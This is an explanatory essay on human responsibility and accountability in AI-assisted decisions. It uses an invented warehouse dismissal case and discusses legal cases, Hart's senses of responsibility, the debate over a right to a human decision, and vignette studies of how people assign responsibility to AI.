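# Human responsibility in AI-assisted decisions: when people expect a person to decide, and what happens when a system does

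## What it means for a person to decide and to answer for a decision

Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use software to help decide whom to hire or dismiss, who gets a loan, how to treat a patient and who receives a benefit. The software seldom makes the final decision. *When is a decision automated?* observes that automated systems in European public administration mostly inform and support the officials who decide, in ways that outsiders find hard to see. A person then signs off, at least on paper, but the people affected often expect that somebody considered their case and will answer for the result. The subject of human responsibility in AI-assisted decisions covers when that expectation is reasonable and what happens to it when a system supplies much of the judgement.

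### A dismissal in seven stages

In an invented case, Marta picks orders in a warehouse, and a handheld scanner records every item. Her employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a productivity system to make or support decisions. An outside *developer* built the system. Marta is the *affected person* because the decision changes her job. In other cases, a decision might change the person's money, rights, health or standing.

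For three weeks Marta's scanner misses one item in eight. She picks 104 items an hour, but the record shows 91, so the software gives her a score of 91 against a target of 100. Under a rule the operations director set last year, a worker who scores below 95 for three weeks in a row goes on a list. The software prints a recommendation beside each name, and Marta's is "dismiss". On Friday afternoon her manager receives forty names and has twenty minutes to review them. His screen shows a name, a score, the recommendation and two buttons. He approves all forty. The software fills in a letter that begins "After careful consideration, we have decided" and has his printed name at the bottom. Marta appeals and explains about the scanner. A personnel officer opens the same screen, finds three weeks at 91, and confirms the dismissal.

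| Stage | What a person could do | What Marta is likely to assume a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare scanner records with stock counts and spot the faulty device | Checked that the figures were right |
| Score | Ask whether items per hour is a fair measure of her work | Weighed her work as a whole |
| Threshold | Test how many good workers fall below the line, and move it | Probably nothing; she may not know that a line exists |
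| Recommendation | Consider retraining, a transfer or another month | Put her name forward after seeing her work |
| Approval | Open her file, talk to her, refuse | Read her file and made up his mind |
| Letter | Write the real reasons and name someone to contact | Wrote it, and meant the words about careful consideration |
| Appeal | Look at facts the software never received, and reverse the outcome | Came to the case fresh |

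When Marta assumes that "a person decided", she means that a person decided about *her*, but most of the human judgement in this process was not about her case. The director who chose 95 probably shaped the outcome more than the manager did, since Marta would have kept her job at 90. But the director made that choice a year earlier, for a whole workforce, and knew nothing about Marta's scanner.

A dispute over dismissals at Amazon shows that a company and its own lawyer can give opposite answers to whether a person decided. Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*, reported on a letter from a lawyer representing Amazon. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the lawyer was answering a dismissed worker's complaint to the US National Labor Relations Board. She wrote that managers could stop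 a warning if a worker's explanation satisfied them, but that after several warnings the system ended the employment automatically. The Week's *Amazon's productivity monitoring system is reportedly making employees feel like robots* uses the phrase "without input from supervisors" and gives a figure of more than 300 dismissals at one site from 2017 to 2018. Amazon denied that any automatic system dismissed people and called the lawyer's statements an error, and Human Resources Online reports its claim that supervisors could override the process. These press accounts of a disputed letter don't settle who was right, and a dismissed worker has much less information than the company or its lawyer about whether a person decided.

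### Support, assistance and full automation

If the software in Marta's case only drew a chart of pick rates, and the manager had to work out what the chart meant and whether to act on it, that would be *decision support*: the system supplies information and the person supplies the judgement. In an *AI-assisted decision*, the system supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft, while a person keeps the formal final say. The difference can affect who is liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) mentions a healthcare study in which researchers advised hospitals to use only tools that present information, not tools that recommend a treatment, until the law on liability for faulty AI products changes. They were concerned that a clinician who follows a bad recommendation may carry all the liability.

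A *solely automated decision* is one taken with no meaningful human involvement. In the simplest case, a worker's score falls below 95 for the third week and the system sends a dismissal letter without a manager. But a decision can be just as automated when a manager clicks to approve it. Involvement is *meaningful* when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and considers doing so. Marta's manager had the authority, but he had only thirty seconds per name and no scanner records, and nothing suggests that he considered refusing. Her dismissal therefore looks solely automated, although it was nominally AI-assisted.

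The label "human review" may not fit a whole process. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, which examines European data protection law, points out that an organisation can automate decisions for some people while giving others adequate human attention. Suppose the warehouse sent scores between 85 and 95 to a manager with time to investigate, and automatically dismissed everyone below 85. Its claim to use human review would be true for Marta but false for a colleague who scored 84.

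### Four senses of responsibility

People might give five different answers to the question of who was responsible for Marta's dismissal and all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in the 1960s with the story of a drunken sea captain who loses his ship and everyone aboard. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and responsible for the loss because he caused it. Afterwards he was also legally and morally responsible for it. He blamed the winter storms, which can be responsible only in the causal sense. Karin Boxer, who discusses the story in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, lists Hart's four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity, with legal and moral responsibility as two branches of liability. Porter and colleagues adapt the scheme to AI. They take for granted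 capacity, the mental ability to understand and control what one does, and treat moral responsibility as a separate sense.

*Causal responsibility* is the most general sense. It is easy to satisfy and carries no blame. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In Marta's case the set includes the false record, the threshold and the approval. If any one of them had been missing, the rest would not have been enough for her to lose the job. So the scanner, the software, the director and the manager are all causally responsible.

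*Role-responsibility* covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that go with a position. The software's task is to calculate and recommend, but it can have no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor, on the dominant philosophical view, a moral agent. The manager's task is to check the recommendations. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. At the least, the manager's role is not achievable with the support he has, and it also conflicts with his other duties if the company rates him on clearing the list by five o'clock. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that role-responsibilities can be unassigned, duplicated or never communicated to the person who holds them. At this warehouse, somebody ought to be watching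 for faulty scanners, but the maintenance team thinks the data team does it, and the data team has never heard of the problem.

*Legal liability* determines who may have to pay compensation or face punishment. The details vary by country, but Marta's most obvious claim is against her employer, because her contract is with them and contractual duties rarely bind outsiders such as the developer. If the manager committed a civil wrong against her, the employer might also be vicariously liable, meaning legally responsible for what an employee did. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability. Vicarious liability is hard to reconcile with that condition, and *What's my role?* says that someone can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the outcome.

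*Moral responsibility* requires more. For Porter and colleagues, an outcome is attributable to someone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Others may hold that person to account, with resentment or a demand for apology, only if he or she also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The manager could have pressed the other button. Whether he could have foreseen a false record depends on details, such as whether pickers had been complaining about the scanners that week. The director may be more to blame, because anyone who gives a manager twenty minutes for forty dismissals can foresee that he won't read the files. On this account, the employer as an institution can also be morally responsible, but the software cannot, because it is unable to choose to act otherwise. Some philosophers fear that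 such arrangements create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody fully meets the conditions.

### What answering for a decision involves

None of the four senses guarantees that anyone will explain anything to Marta. For that she needs *accountability*, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not occur, but their possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. They can also be informal. For example, an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right.

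By this measure, sending Marta a printout of her scores would not make the company accountable. Bovens treats openness as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, because a published fact may never reach anyone with the standing to question it. Her appeal seems closer to accountability, but the officer never questioned the manager or the director. An employment tribunal that could summon them and award compensation would qualify. The actor can also be an organisation, so the company could be accountable for the dismissal even if no individual thought about it.

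Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that responsibility at its most basic is the ability to explain oneself by giving a justification or an excuse for what one did. He contrasts this with explaining oneself *away*. If someone shoves a man into a bystander, the man can explain the collision, but only as he might explain a falling cupboard, because his reasons played no part in it. A manager who offers "The system flagged you" as the whole explanation is doing something similar. But Gardner adds that if the man could have prevented the collision, for example by shouting a warning, we can still ask why he didn't. Opening the scanner records was an action of that kind, so we can still ask the manager why they didn't do it, even if they have a good excuse, such as a lack of access or time.

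Software cannot take part in this exchange. Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, cites a warning on a 1979 IBM slide against letting computers make management decisions, because nobody can hold a computer accountable. In Goetze's example, a loan applicant can tell a human adviser that she is a student, and so may qualify for an offer the adviser forgot. An automated form with no box for that fact cannot take it into account. Marta's scanner is the same sort of fact. Goetze also holds that the difficulty remains even with a very accurate system, because it will still make some errors and someone must answer for them.

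### Predicting a human decision and being owed one

"Marta expected a person to decide" can mean that she thought a person *would* decide, which is a predictive expectation, or that she thought a person *should*, which is a prescriptive one. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Expectations*, shows the difference with two examples: a teacher can sensibly say that she expects her students to do the reading but doesn't believe they will, but nobody can sensibly say that they expect rain tomorrow but don't believe it will rain.

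The two kinds of expectation differ in what has to change when the world doesn't match them. Basu uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper carries a list and a detective follows, writing down whatever goes into the cart. If the cart and a list disagree, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the shopper has made a mistake in filling the cart. If Marta merely predicted a human decision and learns that software made it, she was wrong and can update her belief, as the detective corrects his list. If she believed that she was owed a human decision, the company is at fault.

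Expecting that a person will decide is different from thinking that a person should, and either expectation can be disappointed without the other. Marta may have assumed that a supervisor drew up her weekly rota. When she finds out that software does it, she feels no grievance, because she never thought a person ought to do the job. Her colleague Tomas, who has worked in the warehouse for ten years, knows that nobody reads the Friday list. When his own letter comes, he is not surprised, but he is still angry because he thinks somebody should have read the list.

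Companies can exploit the difference, deliberately or not. A notice at the warehouse gate that software makes all dismissal decisions would correct everyone's predictions at almost no cost, but Tomas would have just as much reason to complain.

### Three ways the expectation fails

The starkest failure is when no person makes the decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter from the tax office that Mr Pintarich took to mean a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. *‘It is a bad look’* recounts that his bank lent him about A$839,000 on the basis of the letter, and he paid. About seventeen months later, the office told him that it had issued the letter in error and wanted roughly A$361,000 in interest within 14 days. The majority of the court sided with the office, and one judge dissented. Sladen Legal's *Decisions,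 decisions, decisions* summarises the ruling as requiring both a mental process of reaching a decision and an outward sign of it. The mental process was missing because no officer had considered his request for relief from the interest before a computer-based template produced the letter. Lian, in *A bad look*, reports a senator's complaint that people ought to be able to rely on official letters.

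The ruling concerns Australian public law and would not decide a case about a private dismissal. But it shows that people can lose money by making a natural assumption. Pintarich took an official letter as evidence that an official had made a decision, and he bore the cost when no official had.

Marta's case is an example of the second failure, in which *a person decided only in name*. This failure is harder to detect because every outward sign of a decision is present, including the printed signature. One cause is time pressure. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, which can affect even reviewers who have plenty of time. The problem has also arisen in European law, where a survey of cases by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) found that processing can count as "solely automated" despite some human involvement.

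The third failure is that *no person will answer for the result*, which can happen even when a person genuinely made the decision. Suppose the manager had spent an hour on Marta's file, spoken to her supervisor and concluded, wrongly but in good faith, that she should be dismissed. If the company then refuses to give reasons and refers her to the developer, and the developer refers her back, she has nobody to ask. A person can also answer for decisions that no person made. A company might let software dismiss people outright and appoint a director who explains each case on request, can reinstate anyone, and could lose her own post if there are too many errors. Goetze recommends something similar, arguing that those who build and run a system should *take* responsibility for its decisions by explaining, apologising and repairing the harm, much as parents do for a child's behaviour. Marta could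 then tell somebody about the scanner, and would probably get her job back, but Tomas might still object that nobody had thought about him before the letter went out.

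## When it is reasonable to expect a human decision

Tomas knew that nobody read the Friday list, but he still thinks somebody should have. Whether he is right depends on whether he had good reason to expect a human decision. Few people would object to a machine calculating their train fare, but many would object to one sending them to prison. Four kinds of fact can make the expectation reasonable: the decider's office or profession, what the decider has said or signed, what the law guarantees, and stakes that call for discretion.

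### Four grounds for the expectation

Some roles exist so that a particular person will exercise judgement. A state appoints a judge to decide cases, and a university asks an examiner to read a thesis because it wants that examiner's opinion. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that judges and doctors have duties to the particular defendants and patients in front of them, in addition to the duties everyone has to everyone else. This reason for expecting a human decision applies only to the parts of the job that require judgement. A doctor who lets a machine count blood cells hasn't let her patient down, but she may have if she lets it choose between surgery and palliative care and merely passes on the result.

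A decision-maker can also create this expectation by what it says, as Marta's employer did in its letter. This basis for the expectation is the easiest to remove, because the company can reword its letters. It also gives people at least as strong a claim to be told the truth as to have a human decide.

The law can entitle people to a human decision regardless of what the decision-maker says. For example, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. People can enforce such rights, but legislators can withdraw them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* quotes the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl as saying that the UK would no longer have a general right to a human decision as of January 2026. A British worker's legal claim to a human decision may therefore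 have weakened that month, even though her job hadn't changed.

The last ground applies only when the consequences are serious and nobody can settle the question properly with a rule written in advance. Serious consequences alone are not enough. A wrong radiation dose can kill a patient, but that is a reason to want a reliable calculation rather than to have a doctor work it out by hand. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, given significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

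### A parole hearing, a speeding fine and a loan refusal

| Ground | Parole hearing | Speeding fine from a camera | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or profession | Strong: board members hold their posts in order to judge | Weak: measuring speed takes no judgement | Weak: a loan officer works for the bank |
| What the decider said or signed | Strong if the members hear the prisoner and sign their reasons | Depends on the notice; an officer's printed name suggests that someone checked it | Depends on the letter |
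| What the law promises | Often a hearing | Often a chance to dispute the fine in court | Varies by country |
| Stakes that call for discretion | Liberty, with a lot to weigh | Usually a modest sum, with little to weigh | Anything from a phone to a family home |

The parole hearing is the clearest case for a human decision, but even here the reasons can conflict. Part of the board's task is to predict whether the prisoner will commit another crime. If a statistical tool predicts this better than the board does, the members' official role is a reason to leave the decision with them, but the stakes are partly a reason to use the tool, because a bad forecast can keep a harmless person in prison or release a dangerous one.

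A speed limit leaves much less to decide because it is a *rule*, which fixes the relevant facts in advance. An instruction to "drive reasonably" is a *standard*, which leaves someone to work out afterwards what was reasonable. Once a camera has recorded a car at 61 in a 50 zone, a person has little to add. The driver may still say that the camera was faulty or that the number plate isn't hers, and she can reasonably expect somebody to hear her, but that doesn't require a person to have issued the fine. If the notice has a police officer's printed name on it, the name suggests a human decision that none of the other grounds calls for, and the sensible remedy is to remove it. A decision can also have high stakes but leave little discretion. A delivery driver who loses her licence because of a fine may lose her job as well, but whether she broke the limit still depends only on her speed.

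A loan applicant may be legally entitled to something that the loan officer's role does not require. A loan officer does not owe an applicant the kind of duty a judge owes a defendant. Susienka points out that a bank may design its system to keep out risky borrowers even if it turns away some safe ones, and a human officer would presumably have to follow the same policy. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of written submissions about challenging algorithmic decisions, reports the National Australia Bank's view that accountability and liability should be the same whether AI or a person makes the decision. On that view, an applicant who could demand reasons from a loan officer could also demand them when software refuses her, but she would not gain a right to have a loan officer decide.

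The law and what the decider has said mostly determine what the decider must do now. The decider's official role and the stakes of the decision are better guides to what the law should require, which depends on why a human decision would be worth having.

### Accuracy, and what a right would require

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects several arguments for a human decision, including the simplest one, that people make fewer mistakes than machines. He is writing about governments' use of machine-learning tools that make predictions from large amounts of past data.

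Huq first argues that the right must require human judgement after the system has classified the person. People choose a system's goals, its training data and the features it considers, so almost every automated decision would already satisfy a right to some human involvement. The operations director's choice of threshold would not count, because he made it before the software flagged Marta.

On accuracy, Huq argues that even the US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires only a process that keeps errors across many cases to an acceptable level, not a correct result in every case. Where people and machines can do the same task, he thinks the evidence suggests that machines often make fewer errors. He is concerned that those errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex. But human decisions can have the same skew and more errors overall, so he sees this as a problem of equality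 that a human decision doesn't solve.

### Respect for the affected person

Susienka's argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Every person deserves *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents.
2. When someone such as a judge or doctor makes a life-changing decision about a person, recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". That means endorsing the decision as one's own, with an awareness of what it will mean for this person's life.
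3. Only a moral agent can do this. AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.
4. So if a system decides, or an official merely reports its output, the affected person doesn't receive the respect that he or she deserves, even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion.

Susienka thinks that handing over hard decisions also harms the people who would otherwise make them, because they get out of the habit of taking responsibility for their society and may stop asking whether its laws and punishments are right.

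The argument seems to leave room for a judge who consults software and then makes the conclusion her own. Susienka doubts that this compromise would protect people, because judges would face psychological and institutional pressure not to override the system. Marta's manager pressed the button, but he certainly didn't bear any moral weight in the thirty seconds he took.

The second step is the easiest to doubt, because many human decisions fail to meet it. In a welfare office or a busy criminal court, Huq writes, a powerful stranger can air your flaws, rank you in a hurry and may dislike you. He suggests that an indifferent machine might be easier to face. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and he thinks welfare applicants might feel less stigma with an automated system. He also suspects that our need for a human decider is a product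 of our time, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary.

Huq's reply shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee respect, not that respect is possible without one. Susienka could agree that a contemptuous judge also fails the defendant. But if most real hearings are hurried, a right to a human decision will often fail to secure the respect she values. Whether people feel more respected when a human decides is a separate, empirical question.

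Susienka also objects that statistical systems judge people by their postcodes or their parents' actions. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me". She adds that probability tells us nothing about any individual case, which is too strong. A doctor's prognosis for one patient relies on what happened to others, and few patients find this disrespectful. Huq replies that a machine can consider evidence about an individual, and that human deciders rely on generalisations all the time. He sees no general objection to using population data for *predictions*, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial.

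Huq is more cautious about using statistics to decide what someone did in the past. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend walking past can see whether it is. Only the friend's belief would normally change if the screen were a different colour. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's wouldn't deter anyone, since they would face the same penalty whether or not they had done anything wrong. Huq considers deterrence the state's interest, so he doesn't think this gives the individual a right. Individual evidence is also different from a human decision. A speed camera provides individual evidence, as the friend does, because it records what a particular car did, but no person is involved.

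### Reasons and a chance to reply

A more practical argument is that the affected person may know important facts that the system lacks. The premise is that a decision with serious effects should be based on reasons, and that she should be able to learn and answer them. A system with fixed inputs cannot consider a fact it has no input for, so a human must hear her before the decision becomes final.

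Huq's main example comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check. Nobody caught it until one conscientious person looked into the result. Marta needed someone to do the same with her scanner.

Huq objects that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied in advance. If a system keeps missing the same kind of fact, he would rather improve its data than correct one case at a time. Language models have since weakened the premise about fixed inputs as well, because a model can read a letter about a faulty scanner, though it may not respond to the letter properly.

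Huq's most important objection is that human review may create more mistakes than it removes. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. People with undeserving cases also appeal, and a reviewer can't easily tell these people, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, from the Catherines, whose cases are deserving. In an essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he adds that wealthier families are likely to appeal predicted exam grades more often, so the errors that remain may fall on poorer students.

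Suppose a system refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. A caseworker corrects 30 of the 50 mistakes but also believes 40 of the 950 people who don't qualify and approves their claims. That leaves 20 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful payments, so total errors rise from 50 to 60.

But a government could reasonably prefer the second outcome, which is better if refusing a family in need is more than a third worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. Criminal courts make a similar choice when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though some guilty people go free. Huq is right that wrongful reversals can do harm, such as when someone on bail commits a violent crime or a benefit could have gone to a needier family. But we can't judge whether review is worthwhile from a total that counts every error equally.

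One of Huq's own cases also fits his general claim poorly. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of the labels were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were false, which Huq says is little better than flipping a coin. That rate is dreadful, but it is about half the rate for the system alone, so people seem to have helped, unless they happened to handle easier claims.

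Huq's last objection is that new facts are often irrelevant because the law already determines which facts count. This is a good answer to someone who wants an exception to a rule, but it doesn't answer Marta, who accepts the rule for the sake of argument and says that the company applied it to a false number.

### Mercy and unforeseen cases

Sometimes the record is correct and the result is still too harsh. A prisoner on parole might miss a compulsory appointment because he was sitting with his dying mother. If the rule has no exception for this, a system that applies it perfectly will send him back to prison. The argument for mercy is that no rule-maker can foresee every such case, and recognising one means weighing things outside the rule, so somebody must have the power to depart from it.

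Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. He adds that it has become rare even in criminal justice, and sees no reason to begin its revival with algorithmic decisions. But someone with no right to mercy might still have a right to ask for it and have somebody consider the request. A prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a legitimate complaint if officials throw his petition away unopened. This weaker right requires a person only at the end of the process, and Huq notes that officials can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided.

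Huq also concedes that human discretion can keep the law open to revision. Designers must fully specify a machine-learning tool's goal, whereas a legislature can leave a law's purpose partly open and let decision-makers adapt it over time. Huq thinks other institutions could do this and that individuals therefore don't need a right to a human decision. In his sentencing example, the discretion that lets a judge be merciful to one defendant also lets the judge be harsh to another, and the harshness may depend on race.

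### Someone to hold to account

A company can appoint someone to answer for decisions that software made, so a person can be accountable for a decision without having made it. Even if somebody must be able to explain a serious decision and face consequences for it, and software can't, it doesn't follow that a person must make the decision. But automation makes it easier for everyone to avoid being the one who answers for it. The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, warns that many organisations may contribute to one AI system, so that victims struggle to identify anyone responsible and may lose their right to an effective remedy.

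Huq discusses worries about power that are related to accountability, though he doesn't treat accountability as a separate ground. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing, so it tends to strengthen governments and big companies that are already stronger than the people they deal with. He accepts that requiring a human decision can slow the use of power. Keeping a person involved in lethal drone strikes, for example, might prevent the number of strikes from growing quickly. But he doubts that individuals can correct an imbalance of power by exercising a right one case at a time. He concludes from fifty years of procedural rights in American criminal justice that the state usually finds another way to get what it wants.

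### A right to a better decision

Huq's tentative alternative is a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. In his Psyche essay, he proposes enforcing the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of where a system goes wrong.

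In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses this approach and says the aim is better decisions, whether people or machines make them. He thinks that many people would prefer automation to waiting years for a hearing, and that society may eventually see calls for a right to a *machine* decision. He also reports that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute, but this is weak evidence because frequent shoppers are likely both to have disputes and to come back. Flint, Michigan, is a better example of how a preference for human judgement can lead to worse results. According to Huq, in 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and dropped an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, going back to human choices that found far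 fewer of them.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, someone has to define "better". A parole system that prevents more crimes may also keep more harmless people in prison, and a bank's idea of a good lending system may differ from an applicant's. Second, the right offers little to a person whom a good system gets wrong. If the warehouse software passes every audit and makes only one mistake in ten thousand decisions, but that mistake is in Marta's case, she has received a well-calibrated decision and is still out of work. Huq accepts this consequence, saying that the main question for Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. That is a sensible way to choose a system, but an odd answer to give someone harmed by its error.

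### If the machine is more accurate

If a tool predicts violent reoffending better than any parole board, the claim that people make fewer mistakes no longer supports a human decision. There is still some reason to hear the prisoner's reply, since a better average doesn't help a prisoner whose file contains another man's conviction. But this now justifies a human decision only where review does more good than harm, and a correction process may be enough. There is also still reason to hold someone accountable, since even an excellent tool makes some errors, but accountability never required a person to decide each case.

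The parole board also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a more accurate forecast doesn't settle that. Huq agrees that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. But people could decide the acceptable risk once, by setting a threshold for all prisoners, much as the operations director did for all warehouse workers. So the need to make this decision supports human control over the policy more clearly than a human decision about each prisoner.

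Respect and mercy are the only strong arguments left for having a person decide in every case. Neither depends on accuracy, because Susienka assumes from the start that the machine may be right, and mercy means departing from an outcome that the rules correctly produced. But acting on either argument may lead to more wrong decisions. If a parole board wrongly refuses twenty more prisoners in a thousand than the tool would, those twenty stay locked up so that a person can bear the weight of the decision, and some of them might not consider this respectful. Susienka doesn't say how many extra errors would be too many. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall and that people with experience of biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and she leaves the public to deliberate on where to draw the lines.

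### A failed right or an emerging one

Jeremias Adams-Prassl criticizes the right on different grounds from Huq, who thinks it lacks a good justification. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl examines the purposes behind the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He still wants human involvement, but he thinks the law has concentrated too much on the person "in the loop", who approves or checks individual outputs. He would add people "before, after, and above the loop". In Marta's warehouse, that might mean workers who help choose the measure of productivity, an appeal officer who can inspect the scanners, and an inspector who can shut the system down.

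The failure of one legal right doesn't prove that a better-drafted one would fail, and it is hard to know what would count as success in protecting dignity. But supporters of the right should worry more about Adams-Prassl's criticism than about Huq's, because someone who shares all of their aims can still accept Adams-Prassl's.

Shany is more optimistic. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), he argues that the right is well on its way to becoming a human right, which everybody has, nobody can lose, and states must protect. He traces it from a 1978 French law to later laws and treaties in Europe, Africa, China and some American states. He considers it a new right because it is hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy or due process.

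Shany applies three tests to a proposed new right: whether people have made moral claims for it, whether there is an analysis of the problem it would solve, and whether it has broad political support. The right to a human decision does well on the first two. On the third, he admits that lawmakers have tended not to claim broad support across nations, though he expects this to change. Shany (2023) describes the tests as mostly descriptive, since they record how people have justified new human rights in the past. Passing them would therefore show that the right is gaining recognition, which Huq could accept and still think the right a mistake. The British repeal also shows that the trend towards recognition can reverse.

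Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023), in *AI: we may not need a new human right*, argues that a new right may be unnecessary because existing laws could provide the protection if governments implemented them effectively. Shany (2025) includes human decisions among the issues for a possible international AI bill of human rights, but recommends starting with non-binding standards. Shany also acknowledges that people may have good reason to insist on AI where it outperforms humans, for example in health care.

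Governments that endorse a right to a human decision may be endorsing quite different things. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters, and says that the endorsing bodies have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. Much of this support takes the form of ethics guidelines. The American example that Coglianese cites, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, calls for a human alternative only "where appropriate". The ICML paper describes three main forms of the right:

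- A right to *contest* an AI decision before a human reviewer suits the speeding fine, where most drivers have nothing to dispute. It comes after the decision, so a dismissed worker may have to live without wages until somebody hears her.
- A right to *opt out* in favour of a human decider suits the loan. It lets an applicant who distrusts human bias stay with the machine, but it is useless to someone who doesn't know that a machine will decide.
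- A right to *exclude* machines from certain decisions suits the parole hearing, if Susienka is right about respect. It protects people who would never think to object, and takes the choice away from those who would prefer a machine.

The paper also warns that it isn't always clear whether a human or an AI made a decision, and that hybrid arrangements will make it less clear. Even a law that banned AI from making dismissal decisions wouldn't help Marta if a court treated her manager's click as a human decision. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller argue that people should have a right to human review whenever AI has assisted a decision, even if a person made the final one. Marta could then demand a review without proving that her manager hadn't really decided.

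## How people judge decisions made by machines

Susienka believes that a person loses something when a machine decides about them, and Huq suspects that people will get used to such decisions. Researchers have tried to find out what people think, mostly with *vignette experiments*, in which participants read a short invented case and rate it on a scale. The researchers vary one detail at random, such as whether a judge or an algorithm decided, so that any difference in the average ratings comes from that detail or from chance. The participants are nearly always onlookers, so these experiments are better evidence of what Marta's neighbours would think of her dismissal than of what Marta would think.

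### Eight notions of responsibility

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked which meanings of "responsible" people apply to software. They ran two online experiments, each with about 200 US residents, using cases drawn from real records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use, had scored each defendant from 1 to 10. The researchers turned scores of 5 or less into "grant bail" and higher scores into "deny bail".

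Each participant read eight cases, four with an AI program and four with a human in the same role. In the first experiment, the program or the human advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, the program or the human made the decision. Participants learned whether the defendant had committed another crime within two years, and then rated statements about the program or the human from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The table shows how much higher the ratings were for humans.

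| Notion | Example of a statement | Human adviser minus AI adviser | Human decider minus AI decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has the authority to prevent further offences | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power | Has the skills needed to protect the defendant's rights | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task | Has the task of protecting the defendant's rights | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation | Should ensure that nobody violates those rights | 0.28 | 0.21 |
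| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | No clear difference |
| Cause | Made a decision that led to the new offence | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Blame or praise | Deserves blame, or praise, for the result | No clear difference | Blame: no clear difference. Praise: 0.46 |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

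The notions of responsibility that participants mostly reserved for humans concern having a job to do, being in charge of it and being able to do it, and are close to Hart's role-responsibility. Participants distinguished much less between humans and machines when they judged afterwards who had caused what happened, who deserved blame and who should pay.

Participants blamed humans and AI to a similar degree, but they didn't blame either very much. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings of all the notions of responsibility, for both humans and AI. Blame depended far more on what the adviser or decider did than on whether it was a human or an AI. In the second experiment, granting bail rather than denying it raised blame by more than a point on the scale, while replacing the AI with a human raised it by 0.03.

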